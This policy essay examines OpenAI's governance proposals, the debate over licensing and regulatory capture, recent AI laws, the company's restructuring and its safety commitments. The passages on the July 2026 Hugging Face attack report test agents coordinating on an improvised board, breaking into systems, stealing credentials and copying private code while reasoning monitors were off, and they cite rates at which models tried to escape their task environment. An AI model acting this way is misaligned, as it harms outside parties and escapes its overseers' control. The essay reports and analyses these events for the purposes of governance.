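Developers have taken much of the voluntary first step. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists commitments frontier developers made to the White House, pre-release testing with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and American companies' signatures on the EU's code of practice. These arrangements give outsiders some access to models, but mostly on terms the companies have accepted.

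OpenAI turned to the second step on 9 September 2026, in "The AI policy window is open". Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough given the prospect of AI speeding up its own development, and asked Congress for mandatory, capability-based rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws, in the hope that they would become similar enough to serve as a national standard. It endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, but said that the recent jump in capabilities had made it reconsider.

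In 2023, OpenAI wanted an authority with the power to restrict deployment. Its federal blueprint would not give CAISI that power. CAISI's role would be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Mowshowitz found it unclear what would happen if the tests suggested that a model was too dangerous to release.

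OpenAI's idea of the third step has also become milder. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) wrote that an international organisation should ultimately coordinate the leading AI efforts and enable the world to slow frontier development when necessary. They did not mention inspections. In the September policy post, Lehane wanted countries to have compatible ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, but did not propose an organisation to make that decision.

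OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards through CAISI and the existing network of national AI safety institutes. The standards would cover how to measure AI's part in developing its successors, when a human must review automated research, and how to classify and report incidents. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, OpenAI said the standards would "not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to adopt them. OpenAI's models were now aviation and financial stability, where countries share standards but keep their own authority.

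This plan is much closer to Trager's approach than to the IAEA, but it lacks the trade penalties that would enforce it. OpenAI may have concluded that it would work better, or that the US government would accept nothing stronger. The second explanation is at least plausible, because President Trump had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" a week earlier.

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would take no part in international controls on AI, which he called a "globalist scheme" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At the same meeting, Guterres asked countries to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

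Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council the next day, at a session France had convened. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for common standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Amodei wanted all countries to agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify what others were doing, which was the closest either man came to the inspections described in the May post.

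The CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic both said that decisions this important should not be left to a few companies. They also promised to slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had called for a slower pace less than two weeks earlier, and that each had released a new model since then.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or creating new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming a clique and forcing others to take sides, and urged them to promote open-source models instead, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Open models would make an agency's work harder, since anyone can copy them. But The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports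 that China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN, so the American refusal was more complete than China's.

Other governments want to go further. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures before the meeting, without the support of the United States or China, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). Britain plans to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

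These countries could begin without the United States and China, though they would have no right to enter data centres there. Ho and colleagues thought that like-minded states might form a club, which could decide faster but might find it harder to bring in others later. Its members could refuse AI services from developers in countries that did not meet its standards, which would give American companies that wanted European customers a reason to press for better rules at home.

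## Whether licensing would protect the public or the established companies

A country can regulate developers on its own territory without a treaty. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted governments to do this through licensing, which would require a company to get a regulator's permission to develop or release a sufficiently powerful model. Critics replied that the companies proposing the rule could afford to comply with it, but their future rivals might not.

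### What Altman asked the Senate for

At the hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards with tests that a model must pass before release, for example to check whether it can replicate itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts to audit whether models met the standards.

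Altman told another senator that he wanted licences for the approach to AGI, which he thought might take a long time, and not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which abilities should trigger the requirement, he suggested helping to create new biological agents, and influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with his exemption for existing models, because he had earlier told Senator Josh Hawley that their ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns.

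Smith endorsed licensing in the Blueprint, but for models like GPT-4, which OpenAI would have exempted in its May post. Anthropic's Core Views does not propose licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, preferred that existing agencies regulate particular uses of AI, so the industry was not united behind licensing.

### Permission beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

Hawley proposed a different remedy, a federal law that would let anyone harmed by AI sue the company responsible. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI companies, answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more. Hawley thought the threat of a lawsuit would be enough to make companies careful.

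In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to be careful if it could not pay for all the harm it might do, or if its victims might never manage to sue. He also argued that regulation works badly if officials know much less about the danger than the company does.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It is worth $10 billion to society. But a company with $50 billion to lose would go bankrupt before it had paid for the disaster, so the precaution is worth only $500 million to its owners, and it would be rational for them not to buy it. A regulator could require the precaution as a condition of the licence. Liability would not deter a company from taking an existential risk, since nobody would survive to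 sue.

Liability could do more than it does now. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts should award extra damages when a small accident could easily have been an enormous one, and that developers should carry insurance. Companies would then have to pay, before any catastrophe, for some of the risk they had created. This works if small accidents come first, which is not guaranteed.

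Licensing is difficult because officials need to know enough to judge what they license. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles" around an agency without scientists of its own. He said that for every regulatory success, one could think of five failures. Marcus's model was the Food and Drug Administration, which requires a company to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. This eases the problem, because officials who are unsure can withhold permission until they see better evidence. Under liability, the public is exposed to the risk while that evidence emerges.

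In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside a supervisor with power to punish violations, and acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and two of its members, Miles Brundage and Jade Leung, are among the people thanked in the May post. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023). They thought the falling cost of building a model would defeat any attempt to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations. They also thought concentrating the market would create new risks, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it.

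### How an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates

Regulatory capture happens when the firms an agency regulates come to shape its rules in their own favor. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the classic explanation. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few firms, which will work hard to get it, while it costs each member of the public too little to be worth fighting.

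Hawley told the witnesses that this was how agencies had worked for a hundred years. Marcus described a milder form, in which the government appears to act but "nothing really happens", except that the paperwork keeps out small companies. Altman had just made a similar point, warning against a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He said the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google".

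The companies' influence might easily begin with offers of help. Tech Policy Press also records that when Kennedy asked whether other people were qualified to run the agency, he was offered recommendations. In the Blueprint, Smith offers Microsoft's specialised knowledge to help governments decide which models should need a licence. Neither offer was improper, and a new agency would need the help. But a regulator that learns what is dangerous mainly from the companies it regulates will find it hard to disagree with them.

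A rule can benefit a company and still be good. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold illegal alcohol, gained from laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits were not evidence for or against the Baptists' view. Similarly, a licence could both prevent a catastrophe and make OpenAI richer. A particular rule should be judged by who would bear its costs and whether a cheaper rule would protect the public equally well.

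### The cost to newcomers

The most common criticism is that licences would protect the leading companies by making it expensive to compete with them. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture through "massive corporate lobbying". Meta gave away the parameters of its models, so it had its own reasons to oppose licences.

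The OpenAI and Microsoft proposals don't support the charge that licensing would protect established companies from most startups, because they would have required licences only for the most capable models. Altman put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. If a licence had added $10 million to that, a competitor that could pay for the training could probably have paid for the licence too.

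Delay could hurt such a competitor more than fees would. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it. During that time the company launched ChatGPT with an older model and became famous. A new laboratory waiting six months for its first licence would have to pay its staff and computing bills with no product to sell.

Licensing would be hardest on developers who publish their models' parameters. Smith's conditions included monitoring after release and checks on customers, and a developer can do neither once anyone can download the model and run it anywhere. Above the threshold, his scheme would therefore nearly ban open models, which competed with the closed ones that Microsoft and OpenAI sold. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) that such controls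 would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to the best models. The restriction also has a safety purpose, since nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. It would serve both the public's interest in safety and the companies' interest in facing fewer competitors, and a regulator would have to decide how much competition to give up for the added safety.

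When Senator Cory Booker asked about industry concentration, Altman said that relatively few companies would be able to build frontier models, and that this was an advantage because they would be easier to watch. Having few companies also makes regulatory capture easier, because an agency with five licence holders depends on all five for information and would find it hard to close one.

A company can gain an advantage from safety without any law. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, who told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the AI giants were building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and chip suppliers. Rolfes was predicting where money will go, and rejecting licences would not prevent that.

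### The advantage to cloud owners

Microsoft had a second business at stake, because it also rented out data centres of the kind that the Blueprint would license.

Smith anticipated the suspicion that licensing would protect established companies. He wrote that a licence holder need not be "a hyperscale cloud provider such as Microsoft", and he would have let power companies and AI developers qualify with their own data centres. This would have prevented a legal monopoly, but Microsoft would still have had an advantage. It already employed security specialists, checked its business customers and dealt with export controls, so it could have met most of his conditions by documenting what it did. A smaller provider would have had to build much of this first.

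If data centre operators had to report large training runs, as Smith suggests they might, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have a legal duty to watch their rivals' most sensitive work, because all three rent computers to companies whose AI products compete with their own. The law could forbid operators from passing the information to their own AI teams, as banks separate departments with conflicting interests, but the Blueprint does not mention such a rule.

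The US government took up a small part of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. This would have imposed new costs on cloud companies without restricting new competitors, so it is a better test of Microsoft's good faith than a licence.

### Whether future danger distracts from present harm

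Another criticism is that senators who spend a hearing on machines that might one day escape human control may neglect the discrimination, fraud and surveillance that AI already makes easier. The journal *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. At the hearing, Montgomery said that one danger of a new agency was that companies might escape responsibility for the harm they were already doing.

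OpenAI's May post gives the critics some support, because it states that "we must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too" but proposes no way to do so. The Blueprint gives them little support, since Smith wanted agencies to immediately enforce existing law against AI applications and companies to label AI-made videos.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in all for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The result doesn't settle whether legislators, who have limited time, would neglect immediate harms to work on catastrophic risk. But California passed a law on companion chatbots within weeks of its law on catastrophic risk, and in 2026 Lehane endorsed both kinds of bill for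 OpenAI on the same day.

The complaint returned when the companies called for slower development. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while prioritizing current dangers less, and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. The analysis, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), contrasts "unproven threats" with subjects less comfortable for Silicon Valley, including surveillance, warfare and uncontrolled hacking by AI agents. Shoker's example is strong, but the hacking belongs in both categories, because it had already harmed outsiders and was also the main evidence that companies might lose control of stronger models.

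### What the companies did when governments proposed rules

In the two years after the hearing, OpenAI opposed binding rules more often than it pushed for them. This suggests that it did not want licences mainly to shut out rivals, since a company with that aim would be expected to push for binding rules whenever a government offered them.

TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In a paper it sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not by itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict duties. The paper is consistent with Altman's later view that only far stronger models should need licences. But it shows that OpenAI argued privately for lighter rules on its own products before arguing publicly for heavy rules on future ones.

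In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe. The company said such rules should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government in their place. This proposal included very little of the binding federal law OpenAI had said it preferred.

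When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to create a heavy-handed system of prior approval like the EU's. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and the EU does not require general-purpose models to get approval before release. Altman could argue that he was rejecting a broad system, not a narrow licence for the most dangerous models. But he had proposed prior approval himself two years earlier, and at this hearing he did not defend even a narrow version. Brad Smith, testifying beside him, concentrated on electricity, skills and exports.

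That spring Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were pressing the Senate to adopt it. Dario Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Anthropic has not consistently supported strict rules. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove from SB 1047 the power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred, and to rely on deterrence instead. This was closer to Hawley's position than to Altman's. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

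This history counts against the idea that the companies were scheming to obtain licences. It fits better with a form of capture in which companies welcome regulation in general but resist specific rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and found that the experts worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided regulation. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence. A company could have called for a licence to set the agenda, with little risk that Congress would create one, but a company that sincerely wanted the licence would have made the same call.

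### What became law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted one piece of the Blueprint by requiring developers to notify the government of very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The laws that followed rely mostly on publication and reporting.

| | Proposed in 2023 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
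|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Notice of large training runs | Yes (Microsoft) | No | No | Yes, within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold |
| Safety standards | The agency sets them | Developers publish their own and must follow them | As in California | Developers write their own under the code and send them to the EU's AI Office |
| Reports of serious incidents | Developers share important safety findings (Microsoft) | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
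| Power to withdraw a model | Yes, by revoking the licence | No | No | Yes |

New York came closest to banning dangerous releases. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this rule and brought the text close to California's. Greg Brockman, who co-wrote the May post, helped fund a political group that then campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

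Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had instead urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or an agreement with federal testers. Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", along with the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

These laws are too light to entrench anyone. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its largest fine, $1 million, is 0.2% of that. The laws also require little that the leading companies were not already doing. In the document explaining how it complies with the Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A government that wanted to prevent an irreversible disaster would need to require more than these laws do, since a developer can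 publish an honest account of a dangerous model and then release the model.

### The proposals of 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal law to go further, but they disagreed about whether officials should be able to stop a release.

Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI for testing, but CAISI could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that a developer would not have to wait for the results if the tests overran a deadline. CAISI and the companies whose models it tests would also work out together how to measure several of the dangers, which is the dependence Blumenthal warned about. Because the blueprint would override state laws, Congress might abolish the existing rules years before the federal tests were ready to replace them.

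Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would let an agency fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. This reverses what the company asked of California two years earlier. According to Developments Today's *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement*, Anthropic at first favoured disclosure because the risks were not yet clear enough for more precise rules.

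Under Anthropic's plan, a company could still release its model unless the agency found a violation, whereas a company that needed a licence would have to wait for one. Policymakers could weaken the agency further by making it go to court for each remedy. They could also forbid it to rely on its own judgement of the risk, so that it could act only if the developer's or an independent evaluator's assessment found a significant danger. Anthropic suggests licences only for the evaluators. To keep developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, it proposes that officials rate evaluators and assign the best at random, possibly with payment from an industry fund.

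The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. A startup would have no obligations until it was large, so these thresholds are a better response to the concern about newcomers than anything OpenAI or Microsoft wrote in 2023. But the rules would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

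The Associated Press asked in September what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from their warnings, and suggested favour with voters before the midterm elections and with investors before the companies' expected share sales. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, ABC News reported. Either motive could be real. But Anthropic proposed that an agency be able to take its products off the market, which a company that wanted only to appear cautious had no need to do. OpenAI's blueprint would not give an agency that power.

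## What OpenAI bound itself to, and what it has done since

No government had made OpenAI's 2023 proposals law, so the public had to rely on the company's own promises. A promise is easier to enforce if it specifies an action, a deadline or trigger, an outside judge, and a penalty. For example, tenants can more easily enforce a landlord's promise to replace the fire alarms by 1 June or let the city close the building than a promise to "keep the building safe".

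Most of the relevant sentences in the February essay and the May post are closer to the landlord's first promise.

| What OpenAI wrote | Kind of statement | When it applies | Who could hold OpenAI to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is important that efforts like OpenAI's submit to independent audits (February) | Belief | Before each release | Nobody |
| "We will talk about this in more detail later this year" (February) | Intention | By the end of 2023 | Any reader, by checking |
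| OpenAI will operate as if the risks are existential (February) | Intention | Always | Nobody, because Altman names no act |
| OpenAI would change its deployment plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted (February) | Conditional intention | When OpenAI thinks the balance has shifted | Nobody |
| A nonprofit governs OpenAI and can override any for-profit interest (February) | Existing legal arrangement | Always | State attorneys general, in court |
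| Somebody should hold companies to an "extremely high standard" (May) | Belief | Unstated | Unstated |
| OpenAI plans to experiment with ways for the public to set limits on AI (May) | Intention | No date | Any reader, eventually |

OpenAI set a date for only one of its promises, to say more about audits, and it roughly kept that one. In October 2023 it published a statement on frontier risk, which AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* summarises, and in December it published a policy that mentioned third-party audits. It also ran the experiments. Three days after the May post, it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for designing democratic ways to decide how AI should behave, though it did not promise to follow the results.

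The strongest constraints Altman cited in February were a clause in OpenAI's Charter, a cap on investors' returns, and the nonprofit's control of the company, all of them outside the essay itself.

### The promise to help a rival

Altman described the clause as being about helping other organisations advance safety instead of racing them. The clause itself, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is stricter. If another developer that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously is about to reach AGI ahead of it, OpenAI must give up the race and help that developer's project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

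This promise specifies what OpenAI would do and gives a number for the typical trigger. But OpenAI estimates the rival's chance of success, decides whether the rival shares its values, and negotiates the details case by case. Suppose it thought Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and that its own chance was 70%. Anthropic's chance would meet the typical trigger, but OpenAI could say the clause didn't apply because it covers only a project that would beat OpenAI, and OpenAI expected to get there first. The clause would also stop mattering if OpenAI decided that it had already built AGI, and Brockman has said that AGI is here.

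In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on condition that the new company adopt the Charter as its principles. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this a key concession, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the change. The coalition pointed out that the clause is not in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, and would bind the company legally only if it were.

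Six months later, Altman published "Our principles", a list he introduced as "the principles that guide our work". He mentions neither the Charter nor any promise to stop competing, although he expects periods of collaboration with other developers. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but does not explain how the new list relates to the old one.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, including the clause that could require the company to stop competing and help a rival. OpenAI's newer published list of principles had no such requirement. That November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits that would ask all leading developers to wait at the same thresholds. That is easier for a company to accept than helping a rival to win, and nobody has to decide which company is ahead.

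### The end of the cap

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Altman wrote in February 2023 that without a cap, the company might have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

OpenAI removed the profit caps in its restructuring of October 2025. In exchange, the nonprofit received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It had previously held about 2%, according to reporting from 2023, plus a claim on all profits above the caps.

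The new terms give the nonprofit more than the old ones if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but less if it is an extraordinary one. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, but if they added up to $1 trillion, the two arrangements would break even at a total return of about $1.3 trillion. If the company eventually returned $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $20 billion under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. If it returned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones, before counting the extra shares. The nonprofit thus gave up the most in the case OpenAI had designed the cap for, in which AGI makes its owners immensely rich.

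Altman told employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. Competition may keep any one company's profits below the old caps, but it does not remove the safety reason for having them, because a company with many rivals may be more tempted to release a dangerous model early. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the right to extra shares gives the nonprofit itself a reason to prefer speed.

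### The nonprofit's power, before and after 2025

On 17 November 2023, nine months after the February essay, the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, who had written the May post with Altman and Brockman, voted for the dismissal. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Helen Toner, whose help is acknowledged in the May post.

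The board had the legal power to overrule the company's leaders, but the company's staff and main investor could make that power very damaging to use. The law firm that later reviewed the episode attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the episode is an imperfect test of Altman's claim about safety. Employees might have behaved differently if the directors had been trying to stop a dangerous model.

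In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a charity for causes such as health and education. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. OpenAI withdrew the plan after discussions with the two attorneys general, whose offices oversee charities. In a letter defending its revised plan, OpenAI (2025) told California that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and own a large share of it.

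OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit's control became narrower. Its mission used to come before profit in every decision, but now has to do so only in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI can therefore consider shareholders' interests when deciding, for example, whether to lobby against a bill. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, which left the nonprofit free to keep it off the market, but the new terms removed that exclusion.

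### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the statement announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) together set 20 conditions. The corporation's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can demand precautions and halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, and a second director had to serve only the nonprofit within a year. The corporation must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

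These conditions bind OpenAI much more firmly than anything it wrote in 2023. They list specific actions, some with dates, and two outside officials can go to court over a breach. Their main weakness is that OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its powers, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security".

Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came out in May 2026, when the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. The names of these models and what was wrong with them are not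 public.

Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed all the conditions that September. It judged that OpenAI had met five, presumably met eight and partly met one, on protecting teenagers and others from harm. It found three potential breaches and could not judge three more, because it was too early or there was too little information. The generally favourable count is more credible because the coalition is a critic of OpenAI, but "presumably" often means only that no breach has become public.

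Its main concern was whether the nonprofit can supervise anything in practice. The committee is made up of part-time directors and has no known staff. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had not yet appointed the second independent director, who was due by late October. The two directors it had added to both boards ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

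The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was the first serious test of the new arrangement. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, partly because the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on these tests.

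Continuing the tests on 27 June and resuming them on 7 July were decisions about safety and security. People can misjudge a danger while caring only about the mission, so the attack does not prove that the directors put profit first. It matters more whether anyone told Kolter's committee about the earlier warnings, because the committee cannot halt something it does not know about. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation after the attack.

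### Audits

Outsiders have tested several of OpenAI's models before release, beginning with ARC's work on GPT-4. These tests fall short of a financial audit, in which the auditor decides what to examine and signs a public opinion. Outside testers of AI models have usually worked with the access, time and model version that the company chose to provide.

OpenAI's firmest commitment to outside review is in its Preparedness Framework, the policy on severe risks, which includes working with third parties on evaluations and on tests of its safeguards. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. *Not For Private Gain* points out that under this second document OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. Outside review is therefore optional in the document that California can fine OpenAI for breaking. OpenAI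 responds that the two frameworks together describe what it does.

The best example of outside scrutiny came after the Hugging Face attack, when METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved and published their own account on the day OpenAI released its technical report. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to strengthen public institutions so that they could evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. The proposal would bring audits close to what Altman called important in 2023, but it depends on governments acting.

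### When to stop a training run

Altman also thought it important to have public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. OpenAI published its own, the first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). That version graded models from low to critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would stop developing a model whose risk was still critical with safeguards in place.

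The April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework kept two levels, High and Critical, and dropped persuasion, one of Altman's greatest concerns in 2023, from the risks it tracked. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the provision contrasts with the Charter, under which a careful rival's success can be a reason for OpenAI to stop competing.

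According to OpenAI, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework did not specify these safeguards, but OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. Until it did, it was supposed to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level.

This rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical hacking skills in Astra, its next model. OpenAI paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements and let some training and evaluations that did meet them continue. On 28 August it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that the release had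 begun.

OpenAI gave some evidence for this judgement from its own tests of its own models. One test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and checked whether a model would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier model. Other safeguards had to catch the remaining 8.5%.

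Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising. The company had designated a model as Critical without first updating its framework, which was 17 months old and supposed to be reviewed every year. This is a strong objection, because the point of writing a rule in advance is to write it before there is a finished product waiting. If OpenAI can decide what counts as a sufficient safeguard after it knows what the model can do, the requirement to halt becomes a requirement to pause until OpenAI is satisfied. That still constrains the company, and in this case it delayed it by several weeks.

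### The Superalignment team

In the May post, OpenAI said it was putting "a lot of effort" into making a superintelligence safe. Six weeks later it announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the core technical problems within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of compute, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 stock. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, that amount would have been about 2% of the total after two years and 0.25% after four.

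Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute. Other groups at OpenAI have continued to work on alignment, but none received the promised share.

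OpenAI gave a similar figure in August 2026, when it estimated that monitoring its models added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them. That is a substantial amount of compute to use for safety, but it goes toward watching current models. The Superalignment team was supposed to find out how to align models that people could no longer supervise.

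### Pauses and dismissals in 2026

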